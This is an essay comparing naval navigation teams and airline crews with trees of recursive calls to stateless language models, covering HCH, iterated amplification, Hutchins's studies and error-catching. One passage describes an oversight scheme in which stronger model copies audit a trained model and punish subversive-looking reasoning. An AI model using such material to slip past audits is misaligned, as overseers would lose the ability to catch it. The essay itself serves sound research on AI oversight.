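# Ship and cockpit crews compared with recursive calls to stateless models

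## Crews and recursive model calls: the two arrangements compared

A crew is a small group of people with assigned roles who run a ship or an aircraft together, normally from on board. On a ship's bridge, one person may steer while another keeps a lookout, a third works out the position and an officer directs them all. In an airliner's cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors. All crew members make mistakes, such as misreading a dial or mishearing a number, but a colleague or the next measurement usually reveals the mistake before it does harm.

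Some researchers in AI safety hope for the same result from a different arrangement. A language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more, receives a question and passes parts of it to other instances of itself, each of which may do the same. Each hand-over is a recursive call. If every instance reasons roughly as a careful person would, and the arrangement catches their mistakes, people might trust its answers to questions too large for one person to check. But the instances lack several things that crew members have, and it is not obvious which of these a reliable system needs.

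### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano's short post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) gives the purest version of the idea. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, while granting that it had plenty of problems.

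Readers asked at once how the process ever stops. If Hugh hands each question on unchanged, the tower of copies grows forever and does no work. A commenter called Vaniver gave the usual answer: Hugh replies directly to any question he can manage, and splits any other into smaller ones. Ought, a non-profit organisation that studied such schemes, illustrates the splitting with a multiplication in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The question is 351 × 5019, and one of the sub-questions is 300 × 5019. One way to fill in the rest of the tree is this:

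```
What is 351 × 5019?            → 1,761,669
   What is 300 × 5019?         → 1,505,700
      What is 3 × 5019?        →    15,057
   What is 50 × 5019?          →   250,950
      What is 5 × 5019?        →    25,095
   What is 1 × 5019?           →     5,019
```

A separate instance produces each line. The instance that works out 3 × 5019 doesn't see the larger problem, 351 × 5019, and the one that adds the three products at the top doesn't see how they were worked out. The calls are stateless, so an instance keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone writes into the next input. Vaniver noticed that if Hugh tried to prove a theorem by asking for lemmas, and the copies asked for further lemmas, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because they can't see each other's work.

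Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into parts that people or models can solve without knowing the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. The copies can add 25 hours of thought. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, they can add another 2,500 hours, which is more than most people work in a year, though nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. Factored cognition depends on whether enough of these short efforts can replace a year of one person's thinking, and the answer may well differ between kinds of problem.

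The bare tree is the clearest contrast to a crew, but Christiano later moved to a richer version. Alex Zhu (2018) explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, that most people use "HCH" for the bare tree, now called "weak HCH". In the richer version, "strong HCH", the copies can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory.

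### Iterated amplification, and why the calls were short

Nobody can build an endless tree of perfect imitations, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to approximate one by training, called iterated amplification. A person, H, works with a model, X, which at first answers at random. H splits a question into sub-questions, X answers them, and H combines those answers into an answer to the original question. Together, H and X form a system written Amplify^H(X), which should do at least slightly better than X alone, so the researchers train X to predict the system's answers. Then H works with the improved X, and the cycle repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns from transcripts how H splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work. If all goes well, X eventually gives in one step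 the answer that an enormous team of copies of H would have reached.

Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 steps of splitting and combining per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the assumption that a person can break any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and do the smallest pieces unaided. Its example is defending a computer network, which divides into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two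 might interact. H can easily forget the question about interaction, and then nothing prompts the copies further down to consider it.

Recursive schemes were built on ten or fifteen minutes of human thought, even though good work often takes years, mostly because the data is easier to get. Researchers can ask many people for ten minutes each, on many questions, and have the results the same day. Few records exist of ten years' work on one problem, and a model that learned from them would have hardly any examples of many of the states of mind it would encounter. Long-term results are slow to judge, too. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a model on the long-run success of public transit designs would mean waiting about ten years for each new data point. Short calls were also attractive because all the reasoning passed between them had to be written down, where an overseer could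 read it.

A single run of a current model can now do far more than the quarter-hour of work that Ought had in mind, so keeping calls short is more a design choice than a necessity. OpenAI researchers described the change to Scientific American in terms of mathematics problems. Tests began with problems that a strong mathematician solves in a second or two, moved to contest problems that take about ten minutes, and then reached Olympiad problems that take about ninety.

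### How present models differ from the ideal

Present models are not faithful copies of any Hugh. They first learn to imitate large amounts of human text, and their developers then train them further, largely by rewarding answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. Christiano's own plan was similar. Zhu calls it a common misconception that the plan consists of imitation alone. In Zhu's account, imitation gives each new model a starting point, reinforcement learning (training by reward) is mainly what keeps it aligned, and the resulting model has no HCH-like limits on how it thinks. An argument that rests on the caution of the person at the bottom of the tree therefore applies only partly to present models.

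Recursive model calls are still used in a recognisable form. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes the simplest kind, a model with two extra commands. "Call" opens a fresh context that holds only the sub-task. "Return" discards the working and passes the answer to the parent. In the basic version the parent does not keep the wording of the question it asked, so the paper also defines a variant that keeps it, and another that puts the original problem in front of every child. Working systems usually add tools, summaries of earlier steps, and stores of notes that outlast a single context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which a long document stays outside the model. The model writes code to search the document and calls itself on snippets, which lets it handle inputs more than ten times longer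 than its own context allows.

Leaving context out of a recursive call can also help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the same recursive computations. The full-context model read everything written so far, and the isolated model read only the current sub-task. On problems like those in training, the full-context model matched the isolated one once it had enough data. On computations only modestly longer than the training examples, its accuracy collapsed, while the isolated model stayed accurate. The full-context model had learned shortcuts. For instance, an inner step sometimes returned a value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training, so copying it worked until the problems changed. Similarly, people on a ship's bridge who hear what a colleague expects to find can mistakenly think they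 have found it.

### Four differences

Memory is the most visible difference. A crew member remembers the present task, including what has happened since the watch began and which instrument has been unreliable. A crew member also remembers the trade, meaning the skills and habits of years, and colleagues, such as who tends to round numbers off and who goes quiet when unsure. A model call has memory of the trade too, often a great deal, stored during training in the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour). Its memory of the present task is limited to what the input contains. It has no memory of its colleagues, though a model that calls a copy of itself does have general information about that kind of model.

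The comments under Christiano's post show how much depends on what each person already knows of the trade. A reader called cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and ten queries, with ten levels in all, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, given some way of passing large pieces of data around, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. That objection is strong for a tree of beginners but much weaker for present models, whose training already covers calculus.

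Crew members have a personal stake in their work that copies of a model lack. A pilot or sailor who causes an accident is often among the people it hurts, a condition known as shared fate. Ought's thought experiment assumes that the assistants are "just as capable and motivated as you are", but nothing in the arrangement produces that motivation. Christiano and colleagues count the absence of private interests as an advantage, since copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them bring no office politics or conflicting preferences to it. They have a point, because a person with something to lose may be more attentive but may also hide a mistake. The nearest thing to a stake comes during training, after which a wrong answer has no consequences for the call that produced it. Zhu describes a training scheme in which a stronger team of copies audits a newly trained model at random and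 punishes it severely for any reasoning that looks subversive.

The two arrangements also differ in how they get physical feedback. Ought says its basic schemes assume that the question arrives fully specified, with no way to ask for more information, and that the system interacts with the world only through its final response. Those assumptions are harmless when multiplying 351 by 5019, but they don't suit a ship, because a position that was correct at noon is wrong ten minutes later and the coastline keeps providing new evidence. Ought does consider ways to bring in outside information. Copies could look things up in sources that change slowly. For anything that changes with each contact, such as a conversation with a user, Ought suggests either a single-use token that only one copy can hold at a time, or rerunning the whole computation after every new observation. Neither closely resembles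 a crew's continuous observation of its surroundings.

Even the early experiments relied to some extent on an outside check, meaning a test of the result by something other than the judgement of those who produced it. In the puzzles of Christiano and colleagues, the program that stood in for the person could look up certain elementary facts, such as whether two points in the network are neighbours. The answers came from the data instead of from X and were always correct. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program used them to test X's proposals. When X named a first step that did not lead from the starting point, the program returned a question mark instead of a distance. This caught errors that a further opinion from X might have missed.

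The remaining difference is that crew members have distinct roles and are accountable for them. A lookout is responsible for keeping watch and a captain for the whole ship, and an investigator can later ask either of them what they saw. In Ought's schemes every instance has the same job: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Only the top instance is responsible for the whole computation, and it has seen very little of it. Ought worries that each worker may act sensibly on what it can see while the computation as a whole goes wrong unnoticed. It suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data for further copies to inspect, but doubts how well this would work, since those copies would also see only small portions. Ought also proposes persistent workspaces, which would at least let later workers reopen a finished answer.

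### Reliability, and a way to test for it

Suppose the copy that multiplies 3 by 5019 fails to carry and returns 15,037. This is a component error, a mistake by one member or call. The copy above it adds two zeros, the copy at the top adds up the products, and the answer comes out as 1,759,669, which is 2,000 too low. The mistake is now an output error, one in what the whole system delivers. Neither a rough estimate of 350 × 5000 nor a check of the last digit would expose it, but adding up the digits would. Since 351 is a multiple of nine, the product must be one too, and so must the sum of its digits, which here is 43. The tree includes this check only if some copy requests it.

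A reliable system, in this sense, produces few output errors despite its component errors. Its members need not be especially skilful. Skill reduces component errors, but as a tree of calls grows, so does the chance that at least one call goes wrong, and the output then depends on whether the mistake gets caught.

Crews and stateless calls differ in all four respects, so comparing their records directly could not show which difference causes the harm. Cases in which one feature is removed or restored while most of the others stay in place are more useful. Airline pilots who meet for the first time on the day of the flight know their trade but have no memory of each other. A pilot who flies a drone from the ground keeps the training and the role but is in no danger. Programmers who each get ten minutes on a shared problem are human, like a crew, but lose most of their memory of the task. In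 each case, the question is whether errors still get caught before they affect the outcome. These cases seldom isolate a single feature. Moving a pilot to the ground removes the danger but also the sound and motion of the aircraft, so a rise in accidents could come from either loss.

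## The navigation team of a Navy ship

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist who worked for a US Navy research laboratory in the 1980s, went to sea on several ships to record how their crews worked out the ship's position. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes the navigation team of a helicopter carrier that he calls the USS Palau. The names of the ship and crew are pseudonyms, but the conversations come straight from audio recordings. The recordings also include errors that someone caught in time, which accident reports mostly leave out.

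### One position fix

In open water one person can navigate alone. Near a harbour the Navy wants the ship's position updated every few minutes, which is too much work for one person, so a team does it. According to Keller and Bazerman's summary in *Review Symposium* (1996), a team of up to ten people on the Palau usually did this every three minutes.

The sailor in charge of the chart first chooses three landmarks ashore, such as a tower or the end of a pier. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark together with a compass scale. The scale takes its direction from the ship's gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north. A recorder on the bridge tells the bearing takers over an intercom when to look, and they report each bearing as a three-digit number, such as 057 for a landmark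 57 degrees clockwise from north. The recorder writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark along that bearing. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on the line. The position fix is the place where the three lines cross. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water.

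The plotter then uses the ship's course and speed to extend its track from the new fix and mark where the ship should be at the next one. Navigators call this dead reckoning. The three-minute interval makes the arithmetic easy, because a ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes. If two consecutive fixes are 1,500 yards apart, the ship is making about 15 knots. *The technology of team navigation*, AcaWiki's summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, cites this rule among the tools that make a hard calculation easy.

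By the end of the cycle, most of what the team needs to remember is on paper. A sailor who has just come on watch can look at the chart and see where the ship has been and where it should be next. The chart serves much the same purpose as the written input to a stateless call, except that everyone at the table can see all of it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which parts a colleague will need.

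### Many errors, few of them in the final position

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams like this one during real operations on several ships, recording sound on two ships and both sound and video on another. Individual members made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but the teams caught virtually all of them, so the finished fixes did not show how many errors there had been.

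The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" is not a measured rate. All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed functioned satisfactorily, so the observations can't show how the same arrangement fails. The observers also couldn't count errors that neither they nor the team noticed. Hutchins had years of experience as a navigator and could replay the tapes, so he probably missed few ordinary slips, but he and the crew might both have missed an error that shifted every reading in the same way.

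Other Navy ships used the same routine. A contributor to the sailors' forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* remembered it from ships' bridges between 1972 and 1987, and added that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time for comparison.

Seifert and Hutchins explain that the errors never go away because experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them. A school can teach someone to read a compass, but people generally learn to work with the rest of a team by doing it, and they make mistakes while they learn. A ship's navigation team therefore has to train its own replacements while keeping the ship safe.

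### How the crew notices a mistake

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for someone to catch a mistake, such as a bearing taker reading 057 as 060. The first is access, such as hearing the number or seeing the line on the chart. The second is knowledge, which here means some idea of what the bearing should be. The third is attention, without which the first two don't help. A heavy workload leaves people with less attention to spare, so it can both produce more errors and reduce the chance that anyone catches them. The last is perspective, because people who use the same number for different purposes notice different things wrong with it. The bearing taker may see 060 as just digits on a scale, while the plotter has to turn it into a direction and fit it together with two others.

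A Navy career happens to bring access and knowledge together. Beginners gather data, for example by taking bearings, and move on to processing it as they gain skill. Bearings pass through the team in the same order, so the plotter who receives them used to take them and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned this arrangement, but it makes errors easier to spot and explain.

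In one of their examples, the ship lay due west of the harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor saw that the ship couldn't reach that point and get home in time. With invented figures, a ship 10 miles out that makes 10 knots needs one hour to get home. It can spend half of the remaining three hours going west, so it should turn back at 1330, 25 miles out. The novice's mark would be 40 miles out, and a ship that went there would get home at 1900.

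The experienced sailor could see this without a new measurement, by looking at the chart and drawing on familiarity with this kind of problem. Such a colleague can often work out what the beginner was thinking and explain the mistake accordingly, although Seifert and Hutchins note that busy team members sometimes only complain. Either way, the beginner remembers the episode, whereas a stateless copy of a model would not.

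Bearing takers often miss errors they could catch. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers frequently act as "meter readers", who report a number without thinking about the direction it stands for. Someone who is looking east and reads out 270, which is due west, has enough information to notice the contradiction. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving bearing takers a display of the full 360 degrees instead of the small part of the scale they normally see.

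That remedy has a drawback, because people who know what reading to expect may see it even when it isn't there. The isolated models of Yang and colleagues benefited from a similar lack of information. Hutchins also simulated groups of small neural networks that exchange information, and concluded that more communication is not always better.

Some ships assign a qualified navigator, called the evaluator, to watch the process and judge its results without doing any of the computing. Part of the job is to check how well the fix agrees with the physical world, which nobody else on the team reliably does. Seifert and Hutchins see the same role in the captain of a ship and in the senior captain of an airliner, a setting Hutchins later studied. But this arrangement keeps a skilled navigator from doing work that might have prevented some errors, and the evaluator often finds a mistake later than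 a check during the work would have. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify this trade-off.

### What the triangle catches

Two lines are enough to give a position, but they will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so a fix uses three. The three lines usually form a small triangle, which sailors call a cocked hat, rather than meeting at one point. A mistake in one bearing normally makes the triangle larger.

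If the landmark is 2 nautical miles away, an error of 3 degrees moves the line sideways at the ship by

2 × 1852 m × tan 3° ≈ 194 m

If the other two bearings are perfect and the lines cross at angles of about 60 degrees, the two good lines meet at the ship and the bad one passes 194 metres away, so the triangle is 194 metres high. On a chart at a scale of 1:20,000, that is almost a centimetre, which is hard to overlook.

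The triangle does not show which bearing is wrong. Two of the lines cross at each corner, so any of the three corners could be the true position. Averaging doesn't help either, because the centre of the triangle is about 130 metres from the ship. A careful navigator treats a large triangle as a warning, takes the bearings again, and compares the corners with the predicted position and the depth.

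How large the triangle must be to suggest a blunder depends on how accurate the bearings usually are. The technical note *cocked hat* gives a test. The navigator estimates the error that half of all bearings exceed, converts it into a distance at the range of the landmark, and suspects a blunder if the largest circle that fits inside the triangle has a radius greater than that distance. In the example, the radius is about 65 metres. If the typical error is half a degree, the limit is about 31 metres and the triangle fails the test. If it is 2 degrees, the limit is about 123 metres, so the triangle passes and the test misses the mistake.

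Even a small triangle is weaker evidence of the ship's position than it looks. Swift points out in the *Journal of Navigation* that the chance of the ship being inside it is at most 25 per cent. If each line is equally likely to pass on either side of the ship, the three lines can fall in eight ways, only two of which put the ship inside the triangle.

MaritimeSA's school text *nautical science grade 10* lists several causes of a cocked hat, including a misidentified landmark, a plotting mistake, the limited accuracy of the compass and an unknown compass error. The last needs separate treatment because it affects all three bearings at once.

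### A compass error in all three bearings

Suppose the bearing takers read their scales correctly but the gyrocompass is off by 3 degrees. Each of the three lines then rotates 3 degrees about its landmark, all in the same direction. The following figures show how the result depends on where the landmarks are. In the first three rows, the landmarks are 2 nautical miles from the ship. In the last row, the ship and the landmarks lie on a circle 2 nautical miles across.

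| Error | Position of the landmarks | Height of the triangle | Distance from the ship to its centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3° in one bearing | 60° apart | 194 m | about 130 m |
| 3° in all three | 120° apart, all round the ship | about 580 m | 0 |
| 3° in all three | 60° apart, on one side of the ship | 194 m | about 260 m |
| 3° in all three | on one circle with the ship | 0 | 194 m |

When the landmarks are evenly spaced around the ship, the crew gets a clear warning and can still find the right position. In Starpath's *Bearing Fix Accuracy*, errors of 6 degrees enlarge the triangle but leave its centre accurate. When all the landmarks are on one side, as they often are along a coast, the triangle is no larger than a single misread bearing would produce, but its centre is twice as far from the ship.

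In the last row there is no triangle. The angle between two points on a circle is the same when measured from anywhere on the same arc between them. A compass error changes all the bearings equally, so the angles between them stay the same, and other points on the arc fit those angles as well as the true position does. The three false lines therefore meet at one point farther round the circle, which looks to the plotter like a perfect fix. That point is 194 metres from the ship, which is the diameter of the circle times the sine of the error.

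A navigator who distrusts the compass can ignore the directions and use only the angles between the landmarks, a method surveyors call three-point resection. But this method is unreliable in the same arrangement that hides a compass error, when the ship and the three landmarks lie on or near one circle. According to an answer on the web page *Can you find your location using the angle between compass bearings?*, resection then fails or gives a very poor result.

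The triangle reveals separate errors much better than shared ones. A misread scale or a wrong landmark spoils one line's fit with the other two, while a faulty compass may leave the fit intact. Measuring the water's depth or a distance by radar would help because neither depends on the compass, but adding another bearing taker with the same compass would not. Copies of one model resemble bearing takers who share a compass to the extent that they tend to make the same mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure this tendency.

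People may also notice a shared error and still fail to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Went Wrong*, a naval training slide, describes a ship on which three helmsmen and their supervising officers noticed problems with a gyro repeater, a dial that shows the gyrocompass heading. None of them explained the history of the problem to the person who took over, and in this respect each change of watch worked like a stateless call. One officer did report the problem to a junior officer on the bridge, but the report never reached the captain. A crew can also lose its outside check without knowing it, as happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty.

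### Losing the compass on the Palau

The Palau was entering harbour when its engines lost steam, and the breakdown also disabled its gyrocompass. A ship of that size can't stop quickly, so the navigation team still had to know the ship's position, now without the compass.

Without the gyrocompass, an alidade gives only a relative bearing, the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow. To draw a line on the chart, someone has to add the heading from a magnetic compass and two corrections. One is deviation, the error that the ship's own metal causes, and the other is variation, the difference between magnetic and true north:

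true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Computing the full sum for three landmarks takes nine additions. If the ship holds its heading, the last three terms are the same for every landmark, so a team that adds those terms together once needs only five additions. The task had suddenly become harder, and the best way to divide it was not obvious to people during an emergency.

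In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how the team found a workable routine that nobody had designed, and anchored the ship safely. After a rather chaotic period of trying different ways to do the calculations and divide them up, its members settled into a stable arrangement that in hindsight looked like something a good designer might have produced. Some of it came from conscious thought, but the division of labour arose largely as each person adapted to what his own task seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

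This kind of recovery needs more than an ordinary fix does. The team members remembered what they had just tried, could see or hear how it affected the others, and knew enough about neighbouring jobs to take over parts of them. Hutchins later returned to his videos to test the idea, set out in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, that such teams adapt well partly because of how navigators use their bodies. In a simple tree of stateless calls, a child that receives a badly chosen part can report the problem in its answer, but it can't rearrange the work with its neighbour. One incident shows only that a crew can reorganise itself in this way, not how often such attempts succeed.

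### Is a crew a computation?

Hutchins treats the whole team as a computational system, which is why he can say that an organisation discovers things. He defines computation as the movement of a representation from one medium to another. For example, the direction of a tower becomes a number on a scale, then a spoken number, then an entry in a log, and then a line on a chart.

Graham Button, a researcher at Xerox who reviewed the book, admired its description of navigation but rejected its theory. In *Book Review*, Button (1997) objects to Hutchins's picture of the team as a "computational machine" with its social organisation as the architecture. Sociologists have long studied how people with different jobs manage to act together, and they have their own explanations, such as shared rules and norms. Button argues that the book's account of what the navigators do would be just as convincing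 without any of the cognitive science. He also thinks the computational model is wrong about individual minds, so extending it to groups only spreads the mistake.

The objection matters for any comparison between crews and model calls. Describing a bearing taker as a device that receives a request and returns a number leaves out why the bearing taker keeps looking carefully on a cold morning, and why a colleague listens for mistakes. A system of models that copied only the flow of numbers might lack whatever made the crew reliable.

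Hutchins anticipates part of this. In his introduction, he grants that computational terms can't fully describe the people in the system, and that military rank and identity affect who talks to whom. He also makes no special claim about what happens inside their heads. His *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* repeats the book's main criticism, that cognitive science wrongly credited the individual mind with abilities that belong to a person working with tools and other people. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in the same review symposium as Bazerman, welcomes the book for locating thought in instruments, charts and groups rather than in the individual head.

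The computational description can also be defended on practical grounds, because it makes it easier to ask which errors will cancel, which will spread, and who could have stopped a wrong number before it reached the chart. The effect of a shared compass error, for example, depends on how the bearings combine and would be the same whoever drew the lines. Button's objection is much stronger for questions about why people pay attention than for questions about what happens to a number after someone misreads it.

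In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, Cosma Shalizi criticized the book from the opposite position, arguing that conventional cognitive science, with its individual problem-solvers, could accommodate everything in it. On this view, the chart is an aid for the sailor who reads it, and we need not suppose that the ship has thoughts. Shalizi adds that the evidence covers one task on a couple of ships in one navy, whose procedures had been revised over centuries. But Shalizi, like Button, values the observations, which are enough for a comparison with model calls.

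### What each check depends on

The checks on the Palau and the other ships draw on different features of a crew:

| Check | Memory | Shared danger | Physical world | Roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three lines on the chart | Only the bearings just taken | No | Yes, three landmarks | No |
| Comparison with the predicted position and the depth | The last fix, course and speed, mostly on paper | No | Yes | No |
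| A senior sailor who spots a beginner's mistake | Of the trade | No | Not always | Yes, as the source of the experience |
| Colleagues who overhear one another | Of the present task and the trade | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| An evaluator | Of the trade | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

One person can do the first two checks. *The American Practical Navigator*, a US navigation manual, notes that a civilian navigator often has to take the bearings and plot them alone. A model with access to the same landmarks and depths could make the same comparisons if someone wrote the last fix into its input. It also seems possible to copy the evaluator's role with a model that only checks the others' work, though it would need some independent view of the ship's surroundings to do what the human evaluator does.

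Most of the checks that depend on people draw on their knowledge of the trade, which present models also have. Memory of particular colleagues plays a much smaller part. A plotter may benefit from knowing which bearing taker is careless, but Seifert and Hutchins stress that these teams keep working even though the Navy frequently replaces their members.

Shared danger is the hardest column to fill in. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that team members seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process they could contribute to, beyond their own jobs, but did not explain why. Everyone aboard had reason to fear a collision or a grounding, and Keller and Bazerman observe that the welfare of all depends on each person doing the assigned job with enough attention. They doubt that military discipline fully explains this behavior, since people on merchant ships and yachts navigate in similar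 teams. Pride in the work or hope of promotion could also lead people to take this responsibility. Everyone on these teams was aboard the ship, so the observations can't show whether people safely ashore would have listened as closely for one another's mistakes.

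## Airline crews who have never flown together

Navy navigation teams cope with frequent changes of members, and airline crews change even more often. Two pilots may meet for the first time shortly before a flight, fly together for a few days, and then separate. Most airliners and military transports fly with such short-lived crews, according to Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*. If these crews fly as safely as crews who have long worked together, remembering one's colleagues can't matter much for reliability.

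### The speed card

Engineers design an airliner's wing for fast flight. To land, the pilots have to slow down, so they extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing that let it produce enough lift at lower speeds. The wing may stall (abruptly lose lift) if they extend them too late, and the fast air puts a heavy load on the surfaces if they extend them too early. The crew therefore needs a minimum speed for each slat and flap setting and a speed for the landing itself, all of which depend on the aircraft's weight.

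Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, looks up the speeds it needs for landing. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display on the instrument panel. In Hutchins's example, the weight is 121,600 pounds, so that pilot opens a booklet of speed cards to the page for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists the speeds for that weight, so neither pilot has to calculate them. The minimum speed is 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed, with the flaps at 40 degrees, is 128 knots.

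Each pilot's airspeed dial has small sliding markers, called speed bugs, around its edge. The pilot with the card reads the speeds aloud, the flying pilot repeats them, and both set their bugs. Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft slows down and the needle moves towards one bug after another. When the needle nears the bug at 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the handle, without either of them having to recall the number.

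The information is in several places, and some of them are much more durable than others:

| Information | Where it is | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds for every weight | The printed booklet | The life of the aircraft |
| The weight chosen for this landing | The open card | The rest of the flight |
| Speeds for this approach | The bugs on two dials | Until someone moves them |
| Speeds just read aloud | The pilots' short-term memory | Perhaps only seconds |
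| Which flap setting goes with each bug | The pilots' training | Years |

Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid because they don't improve anyone's memory. They replace a task that needs memory with one that needs only eyesight. Instead of remembering a speed, finding it on the scale and comparing it with the needle, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to the marker. In Hutchins's view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and the pilots' memories are only one part of it.

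Pilots also use the dial in a way its designers never intended. An orange bug marks the target speed on the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The pilot who is not flying has to call out the difference when it exceeds five knots, and can check for this by looking at the bug instead of subtracting one speed from the other.

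### What the cross-checks catch

Before landing, the pilots compare the two dials with each other and with the card, and each confirms aloud that the bugs are right. Hutchins says swapped digits are probably the most common error in copying the speeds. If one pilot sets a bug at 125 instead of 152, that dial won't match the other dial or the card, so the pilots should catch the mistake when they compare them.

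The wrong card is more dangerous. Suppose the pilot opens the booklet at 102,000 pounds instead of 122,000. A wing's stall speed rises with the square root of the weight, so the landing speed on that card would be roughly

128 × √(102/122) ≈ 117 knots

This speed is 11 knots too low, but the card, the spoken numbers and both dials all agree. As with the ship's faulty compass, one early mistake has shifted everything the crew later compares. The crew can catch the mistake by comparing the weight printed on the card with the aircraft's actual weight, which is shown on a display a few inches above where pilots normally post the card. A pilot may also feel that 117 knots is oddly slow for such a load, but that check depends on what the pilot remembers from experience.

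Hutchins gives a somewhat stylized account, based on an airline's manual and on more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer. On those flights Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds, though other crews occasionally forget, sometimes with fatal results. The paper doesn't report how often pilots set a speed bug wrongly or how often a colleague noticed.

### Procedures in place of familiarity

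Pilots who don't know each other can carry out these checks as long as both know the same routine. Hutchins attributes much of the cockpit's redundancy to the combination of a card both pilots can see and standard training that gives them overlapping knowledge. Captains and first officers also normally take turns flying, so each knows the other's job from experience.

Fixed duties provide further checks, sometimes by accident. The flying pilot calls for a flap setting and the other pilot selects it, probably because the flying pilot needs both hands for the controls, but this also lets a second person check the speed before the flaps move. Briefings cover what the standard procedures leave open, such as how the crew will handle the day's weather. A stranger with the same training can take either seat and know what to do, what the other pilot should do next, and when something is missing.

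Clayton Foushee, a NASA psychologist, doubted that procedures were enough. In *Preparing for the Unexpected* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990), he argues that people who practise a routine too much begin to perform it without thinking. Pilots had answered "checked" or "set" to checklist items they had not completed, because that was the answer they always gave. He adds that no airline can write a procedure for every situation, and that most accidents come from unusual combinations of events.

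Foushee also cites a study of sports teams, in which the players' individual skill predicted 90 per cent of a baseball team's effectiveness but only 35 per cent of a basketball team's. Basketball depends more on how the players work together. Standard procedures make flying more like baseball, since each pilot has a well-defined job and can do it alongside a stranger, but in an emergency that no procedure covers, the outcome depends more on how the pilots work together, as it does in basketball.

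Procedures also fail when nobody starts them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that investigators had blamed at least partly on the pilots. In six of the ten accidents that happened during takeoff, the crew had skipped a checklist or performed it badly while taxiing, and two of those six crews tried to take off without extending the flaps. In 31 of the 37 accidents, one pilot failed to notice or challenge a mistake by another. Because the study includes only accidents, it doesn't show how many mistakes the same procedures caught on other flights.

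### Tired crews and rested crews

The best-known evidence about familiarity comes from an experiment designed to measure how much fatigue harms a crew's performance, reported in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986). Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic flight in a simulator. Half of them came straight from three days of busy short-haul flying, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days.

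An excerpt from Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, posted on the blog Isegoria, describes how bad weather forced the flight's crew to abandon their first approach and how a hydraulic system then failed. The two pilots had to choose another airport and extend the landing gear and flaps manually while approaching faster than usual.

The crews who had just come off duty were, as expected, significantly more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better. They also made fewer serious errors and talked to each other more. The researchers thought this was because most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while most of the rested crews had not recently worked together. They then regrouped the crews by whether they had recently flown together and found that this mattered far more than fatigue.

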